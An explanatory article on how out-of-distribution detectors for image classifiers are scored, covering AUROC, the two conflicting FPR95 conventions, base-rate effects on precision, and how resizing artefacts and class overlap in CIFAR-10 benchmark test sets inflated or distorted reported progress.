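# How Benchmark Construction Inflates Reported Progress in Detecting Novel Inputs

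## What it means to detect a novel input, and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs of a kind absent from a model's training data. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A classifier trained on ten classes will assign every picture to one of them, whatever the picture shows, so researchers pair it with a detector, a rule that flags pictures belonging to none of the ten. Published scores for these detectors have risen steeply since 2016, partly because the detectors improved and partly because of how researchers built the tests.

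### Familiar and novel images

A typical classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but none of these probabilities is for "none of these classes". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that, without a detector, will label a selfie as some dish.

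Classifiers often assign high probabilities even to novel inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. Softmax uses exponentials, so small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem begins earlier, in training. A network trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes both from an airplane, and it may confidently label an airplane "dog" if the airplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. They conclude that no detector that relies on such a classifier can be fully reliable. Still, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that novel images tend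 to get lower top probabilities than familiar ones, and detectors use that tendency.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classifier's training classes and is the same kind of data the classifier was trained on. For a classifier trained on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, another ordinary photograph of a cat is ID. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD), though most work on image classifiers uses the term only for images that show none of the training classes, such as a photograph of an airplane.

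Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, as with the airplane. Covariate shift is a change in how a known class looks, such as a cartoon or a blurred photograph of a cat. Yang and colleagues describe semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$, the distribution of classes, and covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of images, that leaves the classes unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays the same. Taken literally, this condition is hard to meet with images, because a new class brings new images. Any test of semantic shift therefore includes some change in appearance, and it matters how much of that change is unrelated to the new class.

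Whether a detector should flag the cartoon cat depends on what the model is used for. In ordinary image classification, the model should recognise the cat, so rejecting it counts as a mistake. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want the model to reject any image unlike its training data.

In open-set recognition, a neighbouring field with almost the same goal, a model must classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from unknown ones. For example, a model that has learned six of the ten handwritten digits must sort those six correctly and reject the other four. The two fields differ mainly in how researchers build tests. In OOD detection, they usually train on one whole dataset and take novel images from others, such as training on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and testing on SVHN (photographs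 of house numbers). In open-set recognition, they split a single dataset by class and hold some classes back. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the common splits, including six classes of CIFAR-10 against the other four, and 20 classes of TinyImageNet (a reduced version of the large photograph collection ImageNet) against the other 180. Researchers can therefore reuse one trained model across many OOD test sets but must train a new one for each open-set split.

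The choice of novel inputs affects how hard the test is. Held-out classes come from the same source as the training classes, with similar framing and image quality. A foreign dataset may differ in all of these, so a detector can score well by detecting the change of source rather than the change of class. When Wang and colleagues ran the simplest standard detector on both kinds of test, its average AUROC (explained below) was 93.4% on six foreign datasets and 88.9% on four open-set tests, with only 79.8% on the TinyImageNet split. Researchers also label test sets near-OOD or far-OOD according to how closely they resemble the training data.

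Foreign datasets became the norm partly because they were convenient. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work on anomaly detection with deep classifiers often had only low-quality or proprietary data to test on. Hendrycks and Gimpel reused existing datasets, which made evaluation much easier.

### From logits to a score

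A detector has a score and a threshold. The score is a number that summarises the classifier's response to an image, and by convention a high score means "familiar". The detector accepts images that reach the threshold and flags the rest. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) choose the threshold using only in-distribution images, so that a large fraction of them pass. This is sensible because a detector has to catch images that nobody has collected yet.

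Write $f_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$ on image $x$. The baseline score, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's highest class probability:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The max logit score skips the conversion to probabilities:

$$\text{MaxLogit}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

The energy score of Liu and colleagues draws on all the logits at once. In its usual form the energy is

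$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

Familiar images tend to have low energy, so the detector uses $-E(x)$ to keep high scores on the familiar side.

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 54.60 / 64.71, or 0.84. The max logit is 4. The energy is −log 64.71, or −4.17, and the score is its negative, 4.17.

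Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves 1, −1 and −2. The max logit drops to 1 and the energy score to 1.17, but the MSP is still 0.84, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If novel images tend to produce lower logits across all classes, the MSP does not reflect it. Liu and colleagues give a real example, in which a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The logarithm of the MSP equals the max logit minus the energy score (4 − 4.17 = −0.17 for the original logits). The max logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the signal.

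MSP is also less reliable when there are many similar classes. A classifier trained on dozens of dog breeds may split its probability among several of them for an ordinary dog, and the low MSP then makes the dog look novel. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the max logit for this reason. It barely helped in a small CIFAR-10 test, where its average AUROC was 90.22% against 90.08% for MSP. When the training data was Places365, which has 365 classes of scenes, the max logit raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) described how ID images tend to have a higher top logit and OOD images a flatter spread, which is the pattern these scores depend on.

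The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and uses features, the internal numbers from which the classifier computes them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, first average the features of the training images in each class, which gives a centre $\mu_c$ for class $c$. They then estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around their centres. With $h(x)$ for the features of a new image, the score is

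$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class centre, so closer images score higher. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little. The method can only work if novel images have different features from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tried to detect dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score separated novel from familiar images hardly better than guessing.

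### Reading off AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one image in a hundred is novel, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers instead use two rates, usually treating in-distribution (ID) images as the positive class. The true positive rate is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images that it accepts.

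Take ten made-up scores, five for ID images and five for OOD images, in descending order:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

A threshold of 0.85 accepts three of the five ID images and no OOD image, for a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0%. The rates are 80% and 20% at a threshold of 0.70, and 100% and 60% at 0.45. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

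AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, which is easier to compute by hand. There are 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID images at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 each score higher than all five OOD images, the one at 0.70 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.45 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates 90% and above as excellent. By 2022 some benchmarks had scores above 99%, and in the OpenOOD paper Yang and colleagues saw no value in raising such a score from 99.2% to 99.4%. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading methods score so close to the limit that it no longer distinguishes them.

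FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and lower is better. With only five ID images, the threshold must accept all five to reach 95%, so it is set at 0.45. Three of the five OOD images score higher, so FPR95 is 60%. On the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images, the threshold would reject the 500 lowest-scoring ones. FPR95 uses a single threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all of them, and relying on one threshold has its own limitations.

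The choice of positive class affects FPR95 but not AUROC. If OOD is the positive class, the detector has to flag all five OOD images, which takes a threshold just above 0.80. It then wrongly flags two of the five ID images, so the same ten scores give an FPR95 of 40% instead of 60%.

Published gains on these measures have been large. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, reported reducing the false positive rate at the 95% setting from 34.7% to 4.3%. A year later, with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Lee and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 67.5% for MSP and 3.6% for their full method, while AUROC rose from 89.9% to 99.1%. The Mahalanobis formula alone reduced FPR95 to 45.5%. The rest of the reduction came from making a small adjustment to each test image and combining features from several layers of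 the network.

All of these figures depend on the test images as well as the detector. Replacing the two hardest OOD images in the table, which score 0.80 and 0.60, with two easy ones that each score 0.10 raises AUROC from 84% to 96% and lowers FPR95 from 60% to 20%, even though the classifier and detector stay the same.

### How reported progress can be inflated

In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on evaluation across machine learning and sorted the failures they found into those within one benchmark and those in how it relates to other problems. For novelty detection, it helps to split the internal failures in two, which gives three senses in which progress can be inflated.

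A score can overstate how well a detector does the task it is being tested on. If the task is to detect new classes, and every novel image also comes from a different camera, a high score may mean only that the detector can tell the cameras apart. Leaks between training and test data also inflate scores. Liao and colleagues cite the finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, have duplicates in the training set, and that classifiers' performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms when the duplicates were removed.

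Even when each score is correct, a gain over the baseline can be an artefact if researchers tune the new method carefully but run the old one with default settings or a weaker network. In deep metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, several teams gave all methods the same network and tuning effort and found that the best methods differed only marginally.

A real gain on one test may not carry over to other novel inputs. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score alone supports only a claim about further data of the same kind, and only if the test set is large enough, properly sampled and independent of the model. Extending the claim to other benchmarks requires separate evidence that performance holds up across them.

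Inflation in one of these senses does not imply the others. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a case from ordinary classification in which researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking did not change. The old scores overstated performance on new images, but the progress from one model to the next was real. In other cases, a higher benchmark ranking does not carry over to a new task. Liao and colleagues cite work in which models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on chest X-rays.

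Flaws in a test can also make detectors look worse than they are. Suppose the OOD image that scored 0.80 in the table has a dog in the corner, and dogs are a training class. The detector had good reason to accept the image, but the test counts this as an error. Removing the image raises AUROC from 84% to 90% and lowers FPR95 from 60% to 50%. The presence of training-class objects in images that a test counts as novel is called ID contamination, and it is not rare. Yang and colleagues had to remove 1,207 images belonging to CIFAR-10 classes from TinyImageNet before using it as a source of novel images for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

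## What a false-positive rate at 95% recall shows and hides

Papers on detecting novel images usually report FPR95 alongside AUROC, and progress looks steepest on FPR95. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% but raised AUROC only from 95.3% to 99.1%. Some of that contrast comes from the measure, since FPR95 describes a detector at a single threshold. Papers also set that threshold in different ways, and someone using the detector may notice little of the gain.

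### Two measures under one name

Recall is the true positive rate, so "95% recall" is ambiguous until the researcher says which class is positive. FPR95 measures the share of novel images that the detector misses if ID is the positive class, and the share of familiar images that it wrongly flags as novel if OOD is the positive class.

The ODIN paper takes ID as positive, while *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) takes OOD as positive. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, by Yang and colleagues, took ID as positive. A year later, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) switched to OOD, citing Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent. But *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) lists the same Hendrycks and Gimpel paper among those that take ID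 as positive.

Figures from the two conventions are not comparable, even when they look alike. For the MSP baseline on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the ODIN paper reports an FPR95 of 34.7% and the Outlier Exposure paper reports 34.9%. The first means that the detector accepted about a third of the novel TinyImageNet images as ordinary. The second, an average over several novel test sets, means that catching 95% of novel images required flagging about a third of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The papers' improved scores, 4.3% for ODIN and 9.5% for Outlier Exposure, differ in the same way.

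ODIN's developers held out 1,000 images from each novel dataset and chose the settings that gave the lowest FPR95 on them. Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune on the novel datasets they tested, so they said their results were not directly comparable with ODIN's. This difference probably favours ODIN, although its developers found that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered.

Some papers mix the two definitions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, defines OOD as the positive class but measures FPR95 at the threshold where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. *GOLD* (2025) gives both definitions in one paragraph. Software libraries also differ. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* labels OOD as positive, while the evaluation code of another library, detectors, labels ID as positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) avoids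 the ambiguity by setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of ID novelty scores and defining FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs classified as ID.

The choice can reverse a ranking even when AUROC is identical. Take two made-up detectors, with high scores meaning "familiar" as before:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 90% score 0.8 to 1.0, 10% score 0 to 0.2 | all score 0.4 to 0.6 |
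| Novel images | all score 0.4 to 0.6 | 90% score 0 to 0.2, 10% score 0.8 to 1.0 |
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| FPR95, ID positive | 100% | 10% |
| FPR95, OOD positive | 10% | 100% |

With both detectors, a random familiar image outscores a random novel one 90% of the time. Detector A scores a tenth of familiar images below every novel one. To let 95% of familiar images pass, the threshold has to drop into that low group, so every novel image passes too. Detector B instead scores a tenth of novel images above every familiar one. It misses only those at the ID-positive threshold, but to catch 95% of novel images it must flag every familiar one.

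The same reversal occurs with less extreme distributions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated three detectors, each with an AUROC of 84.68%. The one with the best OOD-positive FPR95 (46.3%) had the worst ID-positive FPR95 (80.1%).

### What an operator would see

Suppose a deployed classifier receives 10,000 images, 100 of which are novel. With the ID-positive threshold, the detector flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, which makes 495 false alarms. A better detector does not reduce that number, because the threshold fixes it. The detector catches 35 of the 100 novel images at an FPR95 of 65%, 83 at 17%, and 99 at 1%.

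Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 35 out of 530 for the weakest of these detectors, 83 out of 578 for the middle one and 99 out of 594 for the strongest. The table lists these figures beside the OOD-positive ones, where the detector always catches 95 novel images and FPR95 determines the number of false alarms.

| FPR95 | Novel caught (ID positive) | False alarms | Precision | Novel caught (OOD positive) | False alarms | Precision |
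|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | 495 | 6.6% | 95 | 6,435 | 1.5% |
| 17% | 83 | 495 | 14.4% | 95 | 1,683 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 495 | 16.7% | 95 | 99 | 49.0% |

Under the ID-positive convention, an operator who checks every alarm has between 530 and 594 to check, and at least five in six are false. Lowering FPR95 from 17% to 1% adds only 16 real alarms to a queue of almost 600, though it would look like a breakthrough in a results table. Those 16 alarms may matter a great deal if a single missed image can cause an accident. FPR95 correctly reflects the drop in misses from 17 to 1, but it doesn't measure the operator's workload.

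In general, with $\pi$ for the share of inputs that are novel and $m$ for the ID-positive FPR95,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + 0.05(1-\pi)}$$

Even a detector that misses no novel inputs ($m = 0$) reaches a precision (the share of alarms that are real) of only 16.8% at this threshold when 1% of inputs are novel. This maximum rises to 69% if 10% of inputs are novel and falls to 2% if 0.1% are. ODIN reportedly cuts the false-positive rate by a factor of eight, from 34.7% to 4.3%, but at a 1% base rate this would raise precision by a factor of only 1.4, from 11.7% to 16.2%.

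The same arithmetic applies to detectors of AI-generated images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector with an ensemble whose false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images were AI-generated, precision would be 57% for the single detector and 13% for the ensemble.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested whether a precision figure from one pool of data holds for another. A detector averaged 95.5% precision on two pools in which 100% and 82% of the items were genuine. On a third pool, where 10.5% were genuine, its precision was 18.3%, compared with the 17.7% predicted by the formula.

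An operator who cannot handle 495 false alarms would lower the threshold until, say, 99% of familiar images pass, which leaves 99 false alarms. Two detectors with the same FPR95 can catch very different numbers of novel images when 99% of familiar images pass.

### Thresholds outside the benchmark

The figure of 495 also holds only if future familiar images resemble the test images. When a benchmark treats ID as the positive class, researchers set the threshold using the scores of the ID test images themselves, so the false-alarm rate is 5% by construction. That rate may not hold after a change of camera, lighting or season. If such a change pushed 20% of familiar images below the threshold, false alarms in the example would rise from 495 to 1,980, and precision for the detector with an FPR95 of 17% would fall from 14.4% to 4.0%.

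Current detectors do react to such changes. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet classes to the familiar images in their test. For most methods, AUROC against near-OOD images fell by more than 10%, and for MSP it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. They concluded that detectors are likely to flag the altered familiar images as novel. They did not measure the false-alarm rate at a threshold carried over from the clean images, but it would be unlikely to stay near 5% after such a drop. In this respect, a published FPR95 is optimistic by an amount that depends on the drift.

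The OOD-positive convention requires the researcher to set the threshold using novel images. A benchmark supplies these, but an operator generally does not know what novel inputs will look like. The threshold also changes with each novel test set, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs. Their objection does not apply to the ID-positive FPR95, whose threshold depends only on familiar images.

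One experiment tested ODIN at two fixed thresholds with a CIFAR-10 classifier. At the threshold that passes 95% of familiar images, ODIN missed 4.3% of TinyImageNet images and 50.9% of the house numbers in SVHN. The second threshold, chosen on CIFAR-100, was the point where misses and false alarms were equally common. It reduced misses on SVHN to 17.0% but raised false alarms from 5% to 19.6%. An FPR95 table would include only the first result, although both come from the same detector and the same images.

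### How many images the figure depends on

With ID as positive, FPR95 is a proportion of the novel test images, so its sampling error follows from the usual formula. If the true rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent novel images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

The bound holds because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, and for 10,000 novel images this half-width is at most 1 percentage point. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test set with 655 novel images, for which the half-width is at most 3.83 points. At a true false-positive rate of 17%, it would be 2.9 points.

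A gap of three points between two detectors on such a set can still be real, because both are tested on the same images and their errors tend to coincide. Suppose the first detector misses 40 of the 655 images that the second catches, and the second misses 22 that the first catches. The gap is 18 images, or 2.7 points. Only the 62 images on which they disagree contribute to the uncertainty, and the half-width of the gap's confidence interval is about 2.3 points. Treating the two scores as independent could give a half-width as large as 5.4 points, too wide to distinguish the gap from zero. Readers can't calculate the narrower interval when a paper publishes only the two percentages.

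These intervals assume a fixed threshold and independently drawn images. They don't include variation between training runs, and near-duplicate images would make them too narrow.

If OOD is the positive class, the novel images set the threshold. With 655 novel images, it depends on the roughly 33 that look most familiar to the detector, which makes the measure sensitive to ID contamination. For example, suppose a detector separates truly novel images perfectly, but 6% of the "novel" images in the test set actually show training classes and score like any other familiar image. To flag 95% of the novel set, the detector must flag all the truly novel images and a sixth of the mislabelled ones. At that threshold it also flags a sixth of the real familiar images, for an FPR95 of 17%. Under the ID-positive convention, the same detector would accept 95% of the mislabelled images as familiar, for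 an FPR95 of 5.7%. Its AUROC would be 97%. Without the contamination, it would have an FPR95 of 0% under either convention and an AUROC of 100%.

### Proposed replacements

The oldest alternative is AUPR, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall over all thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues reported it because it accounts for the base rate, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) repeats the common argument that AUROC can make a detector look too good when novel inputs are rare.

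AUPR depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are novel, in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues used one novel image for every five familiar ones. At that ratio, a threshold that catches 95% of novel images and flags 1% of familiar ones has a precision of 95%, but its precision falls to 49% when 1% of inputs are novel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* handles this by reporting average precision, a version of AUPR, separately for each base rate.

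McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPR is not generally the better measure for imbalanced data, and that it can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that researchers often claimed AUPR was better without a citation, or cited papers that do not argue this. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that AUPR gives more weight to the region of few false alarms, where users often operate, but objects that precision-recall curves are imprecise estimates when samples are small and positives are rare.

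Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to measure how much freedom a detector leaves in choosing the threshold. It averages the areas under two curves, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold, so lower is better. Two of their simulated detectors had an AUROC of 100%, but one left a wide gap between familiar and novel scores while the other left almost none. A slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors only with the second. Their AUTCs are 5.2% and 42.7%, respectively.

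AUTC needs scores between 0 and 1, with high scores meaning "novel". The area under the false-alarm curve then equals the average score of familiar images, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average score of novel images. So

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{OOD}} - \bar{s}_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is an average score. The measure is simply the gap between two averages on a new scale, and it changes when someone rescales the scores. If familiar images all score about 0.5 and novel ones about 0.9, AUTC is 30%. Squaring every score lowers it to 22%, although the detector can make exactly the same decisions as before. Max logit, energy and Mahalanobis scores do not lie between 0 and 1, so their AUTC would depend on how the researcher converted them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge the sensitivity to rescaling. They also note that AUTC rewards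 extreme scores over well-calibrated ones and weighs misses and false alarms equally.

A third proposal keeps the usual measures and adds a margin for bad luck in sampling. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, start from conformal prediction, which calculates the share of held-out familiar images that look at least as novel as a new image, with a small correction for the size of the held-out set. Flagging images for which this share is 10% or less gives a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on average over possible held-out sets.

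The false-alarm rate may be higher with any particular held-out set. Novello and colleagues showed this by splitting SVHN images into 53 held-out sets of 10,000. The actual false-alarm rates scattered around 10%, as theory predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. They therefore add a further correction that makes the estimated false-alarm rate an upper bound with a probability the user chooses, and derive conservative versions of AUROC and FPR95 from it. These versions suit a regulator who has to certify a detector and would rather underrate it than overrate it.

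The guarantee requires future familiar images to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that the order of the images carries no information. Drift, such as a change of camera, breaks that condition. For a set of 10,000 images, the scatter in recall was already only a fraction of a percentage point, far less than the shift a new camera could cause.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes testing whether a monitor catches the classifier's errors instead of whether it detects novel inputs. A classifier makes mistakes on familiar images too, so even a novelty detector with no misses and no false alarms would let some wrong predictions through. It would also reject some altered images of known classes that the classifier had labelled correctly. The two tests partly coincide for images of new classes, because any label the classifier gives them is wrong.

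### The case for keeping FPR95

Most of these replacements solve one problem but give up an advantage of FPR95. The expected value of FPR95, unlike that of AUPR, does not depend on the ratio of novel to familiar images in the test. Rescaling the scores changes AUTC but not FPR95. FPR95 also separates strong detectors whose AUROC values are all close to 100%, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a figure at one strict threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting a fixed-threshold measure alongside AUTC. A deployed detector has to run at some threshold, so a figure for one real operating point is more useful to a user than an average over thresholds that nobody would choose.

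The ID-positive version seems better for this purpose. It needs only familiar images to set the threshold, uses the same threshold for every novel test set, and changes less when a few images are mislabelled. With a guess at the base rate, a reader can use the formula above to convert it into expected alarms.

The choice of 95% is the weakest part of the case for this metric. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, calls the threshold arbitrary, and researchers have not always used it. Hendrycks and colleagues used 90% for their text experiments, and some papers use 80%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on systems trained by reinforcement learning, found that much the same few detectors did best on AUROC, FPR95 and the delay before an alarm when anomalies were simple, but that the three measures diverged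 when anomalies were complex. In those cases, the choice of detector depends on which kind of failure would harm the user most. For example, a factory that can inspect only 1% of its good parts needs to know the miss rate when the detector accepts 99% of them.

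## CIFAR-10: how near and far test sets came to differ

Many published detector scores come from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images of animals and vehicles. The six foreign datasets that Wang and colleagues used had become common tests for such classifiers by 2024. They are SVHN, Textures (close-ups of surfaces), Places365 and iSUN (both scenes), and two versions of the scene collection LSUN, one cropped and one shrunk.

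The classes in all six sets are new, and many of the images also look different from those in CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 picture usually centres on one object, whereas a texture fills the frame and a house number is a tight crop of digits. Researchers call such sets far-OOD because they differ from the training data in style as well as class.

The difference in style between SVHN and CIFAR-10 shows up in a network's early layers. Wang and colleagues trained a network on some CIFAR-10 classes and recorded its strongest activation at several depths. In the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced activations much like those for familiar images, and differences appeared only in later layers. SVHN produced very different activations in the early layers but more similar ones in later layers. A detector can therefore flag SVHN's house numbers using low-level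 features, before the network has recognised any object.

### A resizing fault

Some of the difference in style was accidental. ODIN's developers released LSUN and ImageNet images already shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, and other researchers reused the files. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a detector of that name, found that a faulty resizing step had left artificial noise in the images. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced the grainy look of such test images to nearest-neighbour interpolation.

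Shrinking a photograph from 256 to 32 pixels a side means replacing each block of 8 by 8 pixels with a single pixel. Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps only one of the 64. Adjacent pixels in the small image then come from points eight pixels apart in the original, where the colours may be quite different, so edges become jagged and fine detail turns into speckle. Better resizing methods blend several source pixels, so the result is smoother and closer to CIFAR-10's own images.

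Tack and colleagues checked whether the speckle alone gave the images away. They measured an image's total variation, which adds up the squared differences between adjacent pixels:

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Total variation here is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with brightness 2, 3, 4, 5 has a total variation of 3, while the same values in the order 2, 5, 3, 4 give 14. The novelty score is the gap between an image's total variation and the average for the training images. It uses no neural network and no classes. The table compares its AUROC with those of MSP on an ordinary classifier and the best version of CSI trained on labelled images.

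| Novel test set | Smoothness alone | MSP | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, as released | 95.7% | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| LSUN, repaired | 44.1% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| ImageNet, as released | 90.5% | 88.3% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet, repaired | 52.8% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 92.2% |

The smoothness formula beat the trained classifier on the released files but did no better than guessing on the repaired ones. The repair also reduced CSI's lead over MSP, from 7.0 to 6.0 points on LSUN and from 9.3 to 6.6 points on ImageNet. The fault had inflated both the scores and the lead, although most of the lead remained. Scores fell further for detectors trained without class labels. One that learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated fell from 89.2% to 77.7% on LSUN.

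The repaired sets contain a new selection of photographs, so resizing may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of resizing better by resizing the same TinyImageNet validation images in two ways. ODIN's FPR95 was 14.3% with nearest-neighbour interpolation and 49.9% with smoother resizing, while its AUROC fell from 97.3% to 88.3%. The energy score's FPR95 doubled from 22.8% to 45.6%. Few published improvements in detectors are as large as these differences.

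### The near/far rule

In the OpenOOD paper, Yang and colleagues turned the distinction into a rule. Near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style. For CIFAR-10, they chose CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near sets. Their far sets were Textures, Places365, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing).

CIFAR-100 fits the rule well. Its images have the same format as CIFAR-10's, its classes are different, and the smoothness score separates the two no better than chance. TinyImageNet fits less well because some of its classes, such as golden retrievers, Chihuahuas and Persian cats, fall within CIFAR-10's dog and cat classes. Other images show a CIFAR-10 class under an unrelated label, such as a dog sitting in a bucket. The 1,207 overlapping images make up 12% of the test set.

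The overlap with CIFAR-100 is larger. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared class names using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and removed 42 of TinyImageNet's 200 classes, or 21%. For example, "school bus" falls under CIFAR-100's "bus". The semantic-coherence study also looked for known objects under unrelated labels and reclassified 25% of the images.

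With CIFAR-10 as ID, the 12% class overlap in TinyImageNet should give even a detector that identifies classes perfectly an FPR95 of about 11.5%. Yet ODIN's published model scored 0.46% on the original test, and MCD, a detector trained with outlier images, scored 0.01%. To score that low, they had to reject TinyImageNet's dogs while accepting CIFAR-10's, so they were probably responding to which dataset an image came from. Here, the differences between the datasets improved the reported results much more than the class overlap worsened them.

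Contamination of test sets with CIFAR-10 classes matters more once detectors score well for the right reasons. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports an FPR95 of 4.28% on Places365, its hardest test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Several of the 100 Places365 images that its detector rated most familiar showed horses, dogs, cars, trucks or airplanes. The semantic-coherence study found CIFAR-10 classes in 1,305 of 36,500 Places365 images. At that rate, even a detector that identified classes perfectly would have an FPR95 of about 3.4%, so there may be almost no room left to improve on this set.

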